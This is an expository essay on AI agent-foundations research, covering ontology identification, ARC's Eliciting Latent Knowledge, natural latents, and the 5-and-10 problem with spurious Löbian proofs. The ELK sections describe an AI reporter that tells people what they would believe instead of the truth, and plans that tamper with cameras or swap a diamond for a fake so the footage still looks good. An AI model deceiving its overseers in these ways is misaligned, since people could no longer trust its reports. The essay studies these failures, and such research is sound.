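Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, came to the problem by asking how to measure an agent's success. An existing measure, due to Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, adds up the rewards that an agent A would receive in every computable environment M, giving simpler environments more weight:

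LH(A) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(M)) × R(M, A),

where ℓ(M) is the length in bits of the program M, and R(M, A) is the total reward. An agent can raise this score, like any score based on percepts, by taking control of its input. Soares mentions a search program that had the task of designing an oscillating circuit. It turned the circuit board's tracks into a radio that amplified oscillations from nearby computers.

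Soares wants to score the agent on what happens in the environment instead. For simplicity, he supposes the goal is to create diamond, and defines the score as the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. But in this setting, an environment's history consists of a program M and a record h of the agent's actions and observations. The difficulty, which Soares states in words, is to find a function D(M, h) that gives the amount of diamond, so that D can replace R in the formula.

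D cannot depend on the observations alone. One program might simulate a diamond in a glass case atom by atom, while another replays a stored film of the same case. Both produce the same observations, but only the first should count as containing a diamond. D must therefore depend on whatever part of M plays the role of atoms. Soares expects any detailed model of the real world to have such a part, but warns that the correspondence may be convoluted and full of edge cases. The problem as he states it doesn't involve a change of beliefs, since the person keeping score would need D even for a single environment that never changed.

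### An agent that makes diamonds

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asked how to specify an agent that would make as much diamond as possible if it had vast computing power. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* works through several attempts and distinguishes two obstacles. The programmers may not know what diamonds ultimately consist of, because there may be undiscovered physics beneath quarks. Even if they know exactly what diamonds are, they may be unable to find them in the agent's model.

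The second obstacle appears in AIXI-tl, a finite version of AIXI that considers only programs of limited length and running time. Each program predicts the agent's inputs, such as the signal from a webcam. The programmers can interpret these predictions because they are in the webcam's format, but they don't know what anything else in the program means. In an extreme case, the best program might simulate a distant civilisation whose members are trying to predict the webcam. To count the real diamonds, someone would have to find the concept of a diamond in the minds of those simulated people.

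Suppose the programmers instead allow only models made of classical atoms, in a format they choose. Each carbon atom is written as the number 6, followed by a list of the atoms bound to it. The utility function counts every 6 whose list contains exactly four 6s. The programmers now know how the model represents carbon, but real atoms have parts. Like the temperature agent with a purely classical prior, this agent would attribute quantum experiments to a vast imaginary computer, and it would try to make diamonds in the universe outside that computer.

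Allowing more hypotheses does not help if the utility function stays the same. Suppose the agent can also consider universes made of quarks, but its utility function finds no 6s there and gives all of them the same value, c. The expected utility of an action a is then

EU(a) = Σ P(m) × U(m, a) + P(quarks) × c, with the sum running over the classical universes m.

The last term is the same whatever the agent does, so in effect the agent cares only about carbon atoms that have no parts. Even if it is 99.9999 percent sure that atoms have parts, it will choose its actions based only on their effects in the remaining one case in a million. Arbital points out that the agent behaves exactly like one that gives quark universes no probability at all.

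Common sense suggests redefining a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and the electrons around it. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding, and says that nobody had proposed a formula for it that gives sensible results. It can also involve a decision about values. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but has two more neutrons, and the agent's old goal does not determine whether a diamond made of it counts. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person after learning that minds have parts, some of which chimpanzees have.

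The emphasis on physics is slightly misleading. A realistic agent would think about wings when it designed an aeroplane and about atoms when it did chemistry. It would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered new physics, and a goal attached to the old representation could fail when that happened. The problem is therefore more relevant to learning systems, which revise their representations all the time, than the quantum mechanics example suggests.

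Arbital suggests restricting the agent to models whose causes and categories people can inspect. A program could then search the model for things that bond to four others of the same kind, or for whatever caused a set of labelled pictures of diamonds. If the search found several candidates, the agent should ask its programmers which one they meant. De Blanc's method would average over the candidates, as it did with the corridor's middle square. Asking is better, but the agent first has to locate its programmers in its model, which is also an ontology identification problem.

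A commenter on the page accepts that it is hard to get agents to care about things in the real world, but thinks that this problem is an artifact of the diamond example. The commenter argues that because diamond is so easy to define, people are tempted to write the definition directly into a model of the world, which everyone agrees would not work for a real system. On this view, an agent that had learned from its perceptions what a programmer is could use the same method to learn it again under a new physics. This is a good objection to the scheme with the 6s, but it is less successful against ontology identification in general, because an agent that learns from perceptions may learn what makes something look like a diamond rather than what makes it one.

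### The vault and its two reporters

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examined that difficulty in neural networks trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors. Their report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), *Eliciting latent knowledge*, uses the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out the actions whose footage they like best. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of these might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted footage would look just as good.

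If the predictor can forecast footage from a camera someone has tampered with, its internal calculations must somehow reflect the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second network, the reporter, which reads these calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also be right about harder ones.

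To see how this could fail, they suppose that the predictor and the person each use a Bayes net, a network of variables with probabilities linking them. The person has a variable for the diamond's location, with values like "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor has a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. An honest reporter, which they call the direct translator, works out the person's variable from the predictor's. A second kind, the human simulator, takes only the predicted footage and works out what a person watching it would believe. They give these answers when someone asks whether the diamond is still there:

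| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Yes | Yes |
| A robber visibly takes it | No | No |
| A robber leaves a perfect fake | No | Yes |

The training data can include cases like the first two but not the third, because people cannot reliably label cases like the third. The two reporters therefore make the same number of errors in training, and nothing in the data favours the honest one. Labelling mistakes can favour the simulator. If people label 1,000 cases and get 10 wrong, the simulator can match all 1,000 labels, while a reporter that always tells the truth matches only 990.

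Like de Blanc's φ, the direct translator converts states of a new model into the terms in which someone defined a goal. Christiano and colleagues call de Blanc's paper the first account of the problem they know of, but believe that a similar counterexample defeats his method. His method selects maps for their predictive accuracy, and a map that assigns each state to whatever a viewer would infer from the footage can also predict the footage very well.

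### Why the honest reporter is hard to select

Christiano and colleagues test ideas in a game between a builder, who proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker, who describes a situation in which that method would fail. The situation must be plausible but need not be likely. They defend this demanding standard by arguing that a method that works for today's systems might quickly stop working as systems improve.

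The builder might give people better models so that they can label harder cases. In the limit, people would adopt the best model that gradient descent can find and use it to answer the questions. The breaker replies that this model may contain nothing people recognise as a diamond. They would then have a model that predicts very well but in which they cannot express their goal, much like de Blanc's agent.

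Another idea is to penalise complicated reporters. For a small predictor, the honest translator may well be simpler than the simulator, because it needs only rules for converting one set of variables into another, while the simulator has to contain an entire human model of the world. But the translation rules may grow with the predictor, whereas the simulator's size depends only on the human model. If the simulator needs a billion parameters and the translator needs one for every hundred in the predictor, the penalty favours the translator only while the predictor has fewer than 100 billion parameters.

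In a third approach, the builder could penalise reporters that rely on later stages of the predictor's calculations, because the predictor should work out what happens to the diamond before it works out the footage. The breaker imagines a robber who first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the camera is rigged, viewers are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the robber will take it is still uncertain. A reporter penalised for relying on later stages would then do better by reporting what people will believe.

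Every method in the report fails in this game, although Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalising computation time and checking a reporter's answers for consistency. If they had to protect a real system at short notice, they would train many different reporters and reject any plan that one of them flagged. This is sensible because a bad plan would get through only if all the reporters shared a fault, but it does not meet their standard of working in the worst case.

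### How much of the problem is a mismatch of ontologies

ARC describes the main difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and calls this closely related to ontology identification. In ARC's report, Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" only for cases where the predictor reasons with a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human one. A large network might also contain learned optimisers, which pursue aims of their own and would need further methods. The researchers were unsure whether ontology identification made up 50 percent or 5 percent of the remaining difficulty.

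They also doubt that the mismatch will resemble a revolution in physics, with people thinking in terms of atoms and the AI in terms of strings. They worry more about messy differences, where parts of the AI's reasoning match no human concept at any level of detail. Language models already contained some structures that researchers could recognise and many that they could not.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes the difference between its problem and an ontological crisis as mostly one of framing. This is true of the search for a map between ontologies, but the paper also leaves out the translation of goals in unclear cases, which it calls the "other half" of ontology identification. A robber who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake has plainly stolen it, but if someone replaces its atoms one at a time over many years, it is debatable whether the original diamond is still there. The paper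 does not require the reporter to settle this. An honest reporter could tell people that a diamond consists of carbon-14, but those people would still have to decide whether they wanted it.

*Implications of automated ontology identification*, a discussion on the AI Alignment Forum, raises a related problem. If finding the right map requires understanding human values, it is puzzling how a reporter could learn it from a limited set of answers to factual questions. One possible reply is that finding the map for clear cases doesn't require understanding values, which would justify separating the two halves.

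### Concepts that different learners might share

Christiano and colleagues concede that they cannot say precisely what the translation functions should do, or even why they should exist. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis would give a reason for them to exist. It holds that many kinds of learner will form roughly the same high-level concepts if they learn about the same environment. A good predictor would then contain something close to the human concept of a diamond.

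Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when two learners are guaranteed to have a concept in common. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables, meaning variables that neither of them observes. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common.
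- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

For example, anyone can work out the temperature of a gas at equilibrium from either of two widely separated portions of the gas. Once they know the temperature, the exact state of one portion gives no further information about the other.

If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob uses that satisfies mediation, because Bob's latent must carry all the information that X₁ and X₂ share, and this includes Alice's latent. Redundancy is necessary for this result as well as sufficient. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁, and Alice's latent is then a function of his only if X₁ determines it. The same argument applies to X₂.

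This is encouraging for de Blanc's first example. Classical and quantum physics make different predictions in general, but the theorem requires agreement only about the quantities chosen as X₁ and X₂. Where the two theories agree about separate portions of a gas, an agent could carry the concept of temperature from one theory to the other. The theorem does not show that every concept people care about can be carried over in this way. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents do not always exist, and that the interesting ones usually meet the conditions only approximately.

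The vault is a much harder case. If the observable quantities are two parts of the camera footage, a perfect fake looks the same as a real diamond in both, so neither part determines whether the diamond is genuine. The approximate version of the theorem doesn't solve this problem, because it allows errors that are small on average. Suppose one diamond in a thousand is a perfect fake. Watching the footage then leaves only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is genuine, so "genuine" very nearly satisfies redundancy. But Bob's latent could completely ignore the difference between real and fake diamonds and still leave no more than about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about Alice's. A system that searches for plans with attractive footage may produce fakes far more often than one time in a thousand. Adding a chemical test to the observable quantities would help only against thieves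 who cannot fool the test.

The case for convergence in practice is stronger than the mathematical guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down the possible meanings. As evidence that different neural networks largely converge on common internal representations, they cite research that finds apparent human concepts inside networks, engineers' success in grafting and merging networks, and a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues. The results about networks are the most relevant, because babies share a brain structure with the adults who teach them. But networks that learn from human writing and photographs may share concepts because they share this material, and a system that learned mainly from other sources might converge less with them. None of this evidence tests whether a goal keeps the same object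 when an agent changes its model. To test that, researchers would have to give an agent a goal in one model, replace the model, and examine the agent's choices in cases where pursuing the intended object and pursuing its appearance require different actions.

### What survives of the original concept

The later work supports one part of de Blanc's idea, that an agent with a goal about the world needs some way to translate the states of its model into the terms of the goal. This also holds for trained networks that have no handwritten ontology. Because the problem arises under such different assumptions about how people build agents, it is less likely to be an artifact of de Blanc's finite models.

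Christiano and colleagues cite de Blanc and credit MIRI's researchers with working on the problem long before they did, so this is not an independent rediscovery. But Christiano reached the problem by a partly separate route. He worried that training might produce a capable agent with its own aims, and considered having people learn what the agent knew instead of using the agent itself. He then realised that people might be unable to use the agent's model even if they had it.

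Ontological crises play almost no part in this work. The goal of de Blanc's agent becomes undefined, so the agent cannot plan, whereas the human simulator gives a definite answer to every question and can be wrong exactly when the answer matters. Deciding what an ambiguous goal should mean in a new ontology has become a separate problem. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a philosophy thesis from the University of Tartu, had already argued for such a division. It treats ontology identification as an umbrella term for many problems that differ in difficulty and need different methods, including a large group in which the agent's model becomes more or less fine-grained.

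## The 5-and-10 problem and the spurious proof

An agent can choose badly even if its goal and its model of the world are both clear. Suppose it can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it wants as much money as possible. It should take the ten. The 5-and-10 problem is how to write a program that can reason about its own behaviour and still reliably takes the ten.

*5-and-10*, a reference page on LessWrong, gives an informal version of the failure. The agent supposes that it will take the five dollars. It knows that it always takes the larger amount, so it infers that five dollars must be more than ten, and it takes the five. This mistake seems implausible, because the agent could simply compare the two numbers. The formal version is more troubling because every step is valid and the agent still takes the five.

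### Two programs and a proof

Demski and Garrabrant describe the choice with two short programs. A is the agent, and U is the universe, which pays out whatever the agent takes:

```
Agent A
  For a fixed length of time, search for proofs of statements of the form
    "(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y)", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10.
  If the search finds a proof with x > y, return 5.
  Otherwise, return 10.
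```

Universe U
  If A = 10, return 10.
  If A = 5, return 5.
```

"A = 5" means the agent's program returns 5. The programs can refer to each other by quining. The arrow is material implication, so the statement is true whenever its condition is false.

The agent takes the five if its search lasts long enough, even though the ten never pays less. Anyone who reads U's program can prove that A = 5 → U = 5 and that A = 10 → U = 10, but these give x = 5 and y = 10, which does not meet the condition x > y. If the agent found no proof that met the condition, it would take the ten by default.

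Let P be the statement that taking the five yields 5 and taking the ten yields nothing:

(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0).

The argument has seven steps:

1. Suppose that P has a proof. The agent will find it, assuming that the search lasts long enough.
2. P has x = 5 and y = 0, so the agent returns 5. This relies on the agent's rule, which tells it to return 5 if it finds any proof with x > y, whatever else it has proved.
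3. The universe then returns 5, so the first half of P is true. This relies on U's program.
4. The agent returns only one value, so "A = 10" is false and the second half of P is true. This relies on the use of material implication.
5. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true. The proof system can carry out this reasoning itself, because it has the text of both programs. So it proves □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
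7. The agent finds a proof with x > y and takes the five.

The first five steps show only what would happen if P had a proof. Without Löb's theorem, the agent might equally find no proof and take the ten. The theorem turns the conditional result into an actual proof of P.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent takes the five because it can prove that taking the ten would yield 0, and it can prove this only because it takes the five. The universe's program never returns 0.

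The system can prove both A = 10 → U = 10 and A = 10 → U = 0 and still be consistent. The two statements contradict each other only if the agent takes the ten. Together they imply that it doesn't, and because it doesn't, both are true. The mistake is to treat "A = 10 → U = 0" as a prediction of the utility the agent would have got by taking the ten.

The argument requires the system to prove □P → P for only one statement P, which the agent's own behaviour would make true if it were proved. A system that could prove □P → P for every statement P would be inconsistent, since by Löb's theorem it would prove every statement. Suppose that the bookkeeper bound by Löb's theorem keeps books in which any entry automatically takes the money from the client's account. The bookkeeper can safely sign "if my books record that this client has paid, then this client has paid" for every client, because recording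 a payment causes it. By the theorem, the books already record the payments, although nobody decided to charge the clients.

A longer proof search does not help the agent. If the search is too short to find any proof with x > y, the agent takes the ten by default. Once the search is long enough to reach the spurious proof, the agent takes the five, and searching further only finds the same proof.

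People can hold equally strange beliefs about actions they will not take. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who knows they will take the ten and concludes that they would have to be blind to take the five. This absurd belief does no harm because it is about the worse option, whereas the agent in the example has an absurd belief about the better one.

### Why the argument does not work for the ten

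If Löb's theorem can make the agent take the five, it might seem that it could equally well make it take the ten. Readers raised this question about abramdemski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), the version of the example on LessWrong. The mirror image of P is the statement M:

(A = 5 → U = 0) and (A = 10 → U = 10).

If the agent took the ten, M would be true, for the same reasons as before. The argument fails at the earlier step from "M has a proof" to "the agent takes the ten". M has x = 0 and y = 10, so finding a proof of it does not affect what the agent does. The agent takes the ten only if it finds no proof with x > y, and a proof of M does not guarantee that.

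One could try to close the gap with a proof by contradiction. Suppose that M had a proof and the agent also found a proof with x > y. The agent would return 5, and the universe would pay 5. But M implies that the universe would pay 0, so the system would have proved a contradiction. To rule this out, the system would have to prove its own consistency, which no consistent system of this kind can do, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A reader of *Decision Theory* observed that the agent needs a proof to choose the five, but can choose the ten only if there is no such proof.

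The difference therefore comes from the agent's program, not from the bills. If the program instead returned 10 on finding a proof with y > x, and 5 otherwise, the agent would take the ten by the same reasoning. In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, Fallenstein calls an agent a meliorizer if it takes a fallback action unless it can prove that some other action is better. The agent in the example is a meliorizer whose fallback is to take the ten.

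With two actions and a long enough search, this agent will always abandon its fallback, whether or not the other action is better, even though the design seems cautious. Let x be the amount the other action actually yields. The statement "the other action yields x, and the fallback yields less" would become true if the agent found a proof of it, so by Löb's theorem a proof exists. The only exception is when x is the lowest amount the search considers, because then there is no smaller number to assign to the fallback.

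Fallenstein introduced meliorizers to answer the objection that some proof-based agents do not have the problem. An agent that takes an action only after proving that it will achieve a fixed goal, such as getting at least seven dollars, never needs to know what its other actions would have led to. The condition in "if I take this action, I will get at least seven dollars" comes true when the agent acts on it, so the statement cannot be true merely because its condition is false. Such an agent can safely take the ten. The problem arises when an agent compares the payoffs of different actions, as any agent that tries to get the highest payoff must.

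The problem can affect meliorizers as well as ideal maximisers. Realistic agents can seldom prove that an action is the best one available, but a meliorizer only has to compare one alternative with its fallback, which is much more realistic.

### How the order of the search matters

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by giving the five and the ten different roles. A fairer agent would look for any proof of what both actions pay, and take the action that pays more according to the first one it finds. Its choice would then depend on which proof it found first.

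*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a post on the same forum, argues that the derivation fails for such an agent. Even if P has a proof, the agent might first find a proof that favours the ten and stop there. The agent would have to prove that it will find a proof of P before any proof with the opposite result, which generally requires it to prove its own consistency. The objection is correct for an agent that stops at the first proof of either kind and knows nothing more about its search, but it does not apply to Demski and Garrabrant's program, which ignores proofs that favour the ten.

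The derivation can still work, though, if an agent knows enough about its own search. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) analyses a design that treats all actions the same way. In updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent chooses the policy that would have the best results if its program always followed it. For each action, the agent in the paper goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and stores the first payoff for which "if I take this action, I get this payoff" is provable. It then takes the action with the highest stored payoff. To keep the analysis simple, the agent has an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any statement has a proof.

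Suppose the agent checks 5 first for the five-dollar bill and 0 first for the ten-dollar bill. If the system could prove that the agent will not take the ten, it could also prove "if I take the ten, I get 0", because the condition would be provably false. The agent would then store 0 for the ten and 5 for the five, since 5 is the correct payoff and the first value it checks. It would therefore take the five and not the ten. So the system can prove that if there is a proof that the agent will not take the ten, then the agent will not take it. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof, and the agent takes the five.

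Benson-Tilsen proves that for each action the agent stores either the true payoff or the first one it checks. He also gives a rule for working out which action it takes from these numbers. If possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10 and the agent takes the ten in case of a tie, his rule gives these results:

| | Checks 0 first for the ten | Checks 5 first for the ten | Checks 10 first for the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
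| **Checks 0 first for the five** | Takes the ten | Takes the ten | Takes the ten |
| **Checks 5 first for the five** | Takes the five | Takes the ten | Takes the ten |
| **Checks 10 first for the five** | Takes the five | Takes the ten | Takes the ten |

The agent goes wrong in only two of the nine cases, and both involve checking the bills' payoffs in different orders. But if ties go to the five, it goes wrong in five cases, including the one where it checks 0, then 5, then 10 for both bills. Few programmers would see a danger in listing payoffs from lowest to highest, or in breaking ties in favour of the first action listed.

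The agent can also make the right choice for a spurious reason. If it checks 0 first for both bills and ties go to the ten, one can prove by Löb's theorem that it will not take the five. It stores 0 for the five and 10 for the ten, and takes the ten. Someone who saw only its choices would have no reason to suspect that its estimate for the five was wrong.

Benson-Tilsen marks two steps of the general derivation that are not always available. Both go from "there is a proof" to "the agent will find that proof", which requires the agent to know that no competing proof comes first. If the steps always worked, the agent could prove that it takes the five and, by the mirror-image argument, that it takes the ten, which would be a contradiction in the proof system. The steps' dependence on the search order prevents this. He also shows that checking the highest possible payoff first for every action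 is the only order that guarantees the best choice whatever the payoffs are. This order amounts to a version of the chicken rule, one of the proposed repairs.

### A search of limited length

Benson-Tilsen's oracle can tell whether a statement has a proof of any length, but Demski and Garrabrant's agent must eventually stop searching. Löb's theorem in its usual form does not cover this case, because it establishes that P has a proof, but that proof could be too long for the agent to find.

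Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of the theorem for limited searches. He measures the length of a proof in characters, since a proof of only three lines could still have a line too long for any computer to store. He writes □ₙP for "P has a proof of at most n characters". The theorem concerns a statement p(k) that depends on a number k, such as the length of an agent's search. If the system proves that

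□_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k,

then there is some threshold beyond which the system proves p(k) for every k. The function f gives the number of characters allowed for each k, and it has to grow faster than a certain minimum rate.

For the two bills, suppose the agent checks all proofs of up to k characters, and let P(k) be the statement P about this agent. If P(k) has a proof of at most k characters, the agent finds it and takes the five, which makes P(k) true. The system can prove this implication for every k at once, so by Critch's theorem P(k) is true for every sufficiently large k. P(k) includes the claim that taking the ten pays 0, which would be false if the agent took the ten, because the universe would then pay 10. So an agent with a large enough limit takes the five.

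Stating the length limit adds little to the proof. The system writes numbers in binary, so a limit of one million characters takes only 20 digits to write down. As the limit increases, a general argument that mentions it a few times grows very slowly, while the space available for proofs grows in proportion to the limit, so the argument fits easily once the limit is large enough.

Critch studied a case where this kind of reasoning has a good result. Two copies of a program called FairBot play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each copy can read the other's source code, and it cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most k characters that the other will cooperate. For large k, both programs find the proof and cooperate, although it looks as though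 each would wait for the other and both would defect. Critch reports that every one of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen face the question without hints got it wrong at first, as he had himself. The proof of cooperation makes the programs cooperate, just as a proof that the ten is worthless makes the agent in the 5-and-10 problem leave it on the table.

The theorem shows that the problem can arise even when the search is limited. It does not show that a real computer could find the spurious proof by trying every possible proof. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 characters, and any proof about the behaviour of two programs is likely to be much longer. A more selective prover might still find the spurious proof, or someone could give it to the agent.

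### A proof searcher that deceives its agent

In the earliest formal example, the agent does get its proof from somewhere else. Vladimir Slepnev gave this example in March 2012, under his forum name cousin_it, in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. Fallenstein had been the first to point out that spurious proofs were a problem for updateless decision theory, and two LessWrong members had asked for a precise version of the problem. Fallenstein's workshop note, which Demski and Garrabrant cite for the 5-and-10 problem, came more than a year after Slepnev's example and refers to it.

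The agent in the example accepts a proof as input. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, it decides by its own methods. This seems safe because the agent checks every proof before it acts. The agent gets 5 for action 1 and 10 for any other action.

An attacker might try to write down a misleading proof and give it to the agent. The proof would have to be about what the agent does when it receives that same proof, so it would have to contain a copy of itself, and no proof is long enough for that. cousin_it gets round this with a third program, Q, which generates the proof. The proof can then refer to Q's output without containing it:

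```
Universe U
  If A(Q()) = 1, return 5.
  Otherwise, return 10.

Agent A is given a proof. If the proof is valid and shows, for some action a and utility u, that "A(Q()) = a → U = u, and A(Q()) ≠ a → U ≤ u", then A returns a. Otherwise, A decides by other methods.

Proof searcher Q
  Go through all possible proofs until one of them proves X, and return it.
```

Here X is the statement that action 1 pays 5 and that no other action pays more than 5:

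"A(Q()) = 1 → U = 5, and A(Q()) ≠ 1 → U ≤ 5".

The rest of the argument resembles the earlier derivation. If X has a proof, Q will eventually find it and pass it to the agent, which will verify it and take action 1. The universe will then return 5, so the first half of X will be true, and the second half will be true because its condition is false. The proof system can establish all this from the programs, so by Löb's theorem X has a proof. Q finds it, and the agent gets 5 when it could have had 10.

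Every proof that Q produces is valid, so the agent cannot protect itself by checking more carefully. Vladimir Nesov, one of the people who had asked for the example, explained in a comment that Q differs from an ordinary proof searcher only in which proofs it ignores. An ordinary searcher accepts any proof that settles the question, but Q skips the natural ones until it finds the one it was written to find. If an agent takes such a program seriously, he wrote, "it can argue you into doing anything at all".

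Demski and Garrabrant's agent does much the same thing to itself. Its program ignores proofs that the ten is better and stops only when it finds a proof that the five is better. A separate, hostile program is therefore unnecessary if the agent's own search has the same bias.

cousin_it was also concerned that such a bias could arise by accident. Suppose the universe has to complete a long and complicated calculation before it pays 10 for the other action. The natural proof that this action is better has to follow the calculation to its end. The spurious proof can skip it completely, because it only needs to show that the agent takes action 1 and so the calculation never happens. If the natural proof takes a million characters and the spurious one ten thousand, making the calculation ten times longer would add millions of characters to the natural proof and hardly any to the spurious one.

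A programmer might reasonably make the agent start with the actions that are likely to have short proofs. It would then start with action 1, and if it kept looking for a proof in favour of that action, it would be doing what Q does. In a variant of the example, the long calculation ends in a payment of 0 instead of 10. Action 1 is then better, but the agent may choose it by luck, because of a spurious proof.

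It is less clear what happens to an agent that has no bias towards any action and acts on the shortest proof it can find. In the original 5-and-10 problem, it takes the ten, because the natural proof is very short. Demski and Garrabrant claim that the shortest proof will be spurious if one replaces the universe with an equivalent program that is harder to predict. They do not derive this claim, and the discussion of cousin_it's post suggests that deriving it would be difficult. A commenter there asked whether someone could design a universe so that a chosen spurious proof would come first, and cousin_it replied that he did not know.

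Another commenter proposed several such universes, but none settled the matter. The proofs for the early versions had to show that the agent would not find a different proof first, and cousin_it objected that this assumed the proof system was consistent. The same obstacle defeats the mirror-image argument for the ten. A later version used a universe with a stronger proof system, which takes the consistency of the agent's system as an axiom, but cousin_it questioned a step in that argument too. Spurious proofs are therefore a demonstrated problem for agents that favour one conclusion or search in certain known orders, and a plausible problem for agents that look for the shortest proof.

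As written, Q tries all proofs in order, which takes exponential time. In the discussion, cousin_it asked whether Q could instead build the spurious proof directly by following the steps of Löb's argument. A commenter sketched a version that joins three pieces: a proof that X is true if Q returns a valid proof of it, a proof that Q does return one, and X itself. If something like this worked, a hostile program could produce the spurious proof as quickly as an ordinary one, without the exponential search.

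### Whether the program is just badly written

A natural reaction to the two programs is that the agent does what it was programmed to do. One commenter on *Decision Theory* pointed out that it never tries to get the highest payoff. Its rule is to return 5 if it finds a proof with x > y, and such a proof exists. On this view, the example shows only that a program with a strange rule behaves strangely. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* makes a similar complaint about an agent that searches for one particular statement and ignores everything else.

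Demski agreed that the program does not calculate a maximum, but replied that it is meant to do well and does badly. Someone who had never heard of spurious proofs could look at the program and see nothing wrong with it. Demski said this had more or less happened, since the example goes back to something people had once seriously proposed.

The other sources mostly support him on the history. Fallenstein and Benson-Tilsen both describe a design of cousin_it's in which the agent tries to prove the payoff of each action and takes the action with the highest. This is a sensible way to program an agent to choose the best action, and it contains no instruction to favour the five. However, it is more symmetrical than the program in Demski and Garrabrant's example, so it fails only for some search orders. The example exaggerates how easily a reasonable design goes wrong, but the objection still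 fails, because a programmer who lists payoffs in ascending order and lets ties go to the first action has made no obvious mistake.

In the 5-and-10 problem, the universe pays the same to any program that takes the ten. Benson-Tilsen notes that the agent could therefore ask what the universe would pay an arbitrary program that returned 10, instead of proving things about itself. Such programs exist, so the statement's condition would not be false, and the agent would get the right answer. Demski says much the same about an agent that reasons only about its environment and ignores what it knows of its own source code.

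Benson-Tilsen does not do this because he wants to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves. In an example Garrabrant gives in the comments on *Decision Theory*, two agents with identical source code each choose between a five and a ten, and both get nothing if their choices differ. Suppose one agent expects its twin to take the five, and considers what would happen if a different program took its place and returned 10. The choices would differ and it would get nothing, so it takes the five. Its twin reasons in the same way, and both end up with five dollars. An agent that instead considers what follows if its own program returns 10 can prove that its twin will return 10 too, so both could get ten dollars. The design therefore deliberately includes statements about the agent's own program, which also make spurious proofs possible.

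A reply to *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* argues that the problem does not depend on any particular program. An agent that will take the ten still has to consider what would happen if it took the five, and something must have led it to take the five in that imagined case. Any decision method has to handle this. The commenter who had pointed out that the program never tries to get the highest payoff reported being "selectively blind", when making such comparisons, to the fact that a person who wants the most money would never choose the smaller amount. Demski thought many people would recognise this, and that the remaining task is to specify exactly what an agent should be blind to in order to choose well reliably.

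## Spurious counterfactuals beyond proof search, and attempted repairs

An agent can undervalue the ten-dollar bill without proving anything about it. Demski and Garrabrant use the term "spurious counterfactual" for the general problem, in which an agent's method of predicting an action's consequences undervalues the action, so the agent avoids it and may never get the evidence that would raise the estimate. A diner who wrongly thinks a restaurant is bad, and so never eats there, is in a similar position. A spurious proof is especially hard to correct because leaving the ten on the table both hides the error and makes "if I take the ten, I get 0" true as a material implication.

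### An agent that takes the ten only by accident

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left-hand path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and many other bad things would follow. They argue that if the agent goes left only to avoid those consequences, its reasoning has gone wrong.

The same thing can happen with the two bills. Suppose an agent is in the habit of taking the five, but one time in a thousand a hardware fault makes it take the ten. The fault also does 8 dollars' worth of damage. The agent calculates expected utility from conditional probabilities, so it needs to know how likely a fault is if it takes the ten:

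P(fault | ten) = P(fault and ten) / P(ten) = 0.001 / 0.001 = 1

It therefore values the ten at 10 − 8 = 2 dollars and the five at 5 dollars, so it takes the five. This matches its records, because it has ended up with 2 dollars every time it has taken the ten. More experience of the same kind will not change the estimate, even though the agent would have 10 dollars if it took the ten without a fault.

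An agent that normally took the ten would also keep its habit. If the fault made it take the five, it would value the ten at 10 dollars and the five at 5 − 8 = −3. The habit of taking the five lasts only if the damage exceeds the 5-dollar difference between the bills. With damage of 4 dollars, the agent would value the ten at 6 dollars and switch to it.

A commonly suggested repair is to add a little uncertainty, since even an agent that knows its source code perfectly cannot be sure about its hardware. This removes the 0/0 that comes from conditioning on an impossible action, but the value that replaces it describes what happens when the agent malfunctions. Making faults rarer does not help. If the agent would take the action only because of a fault, the probability of a fault given that action is 1, even if such faults have a one in a million chance of happening.

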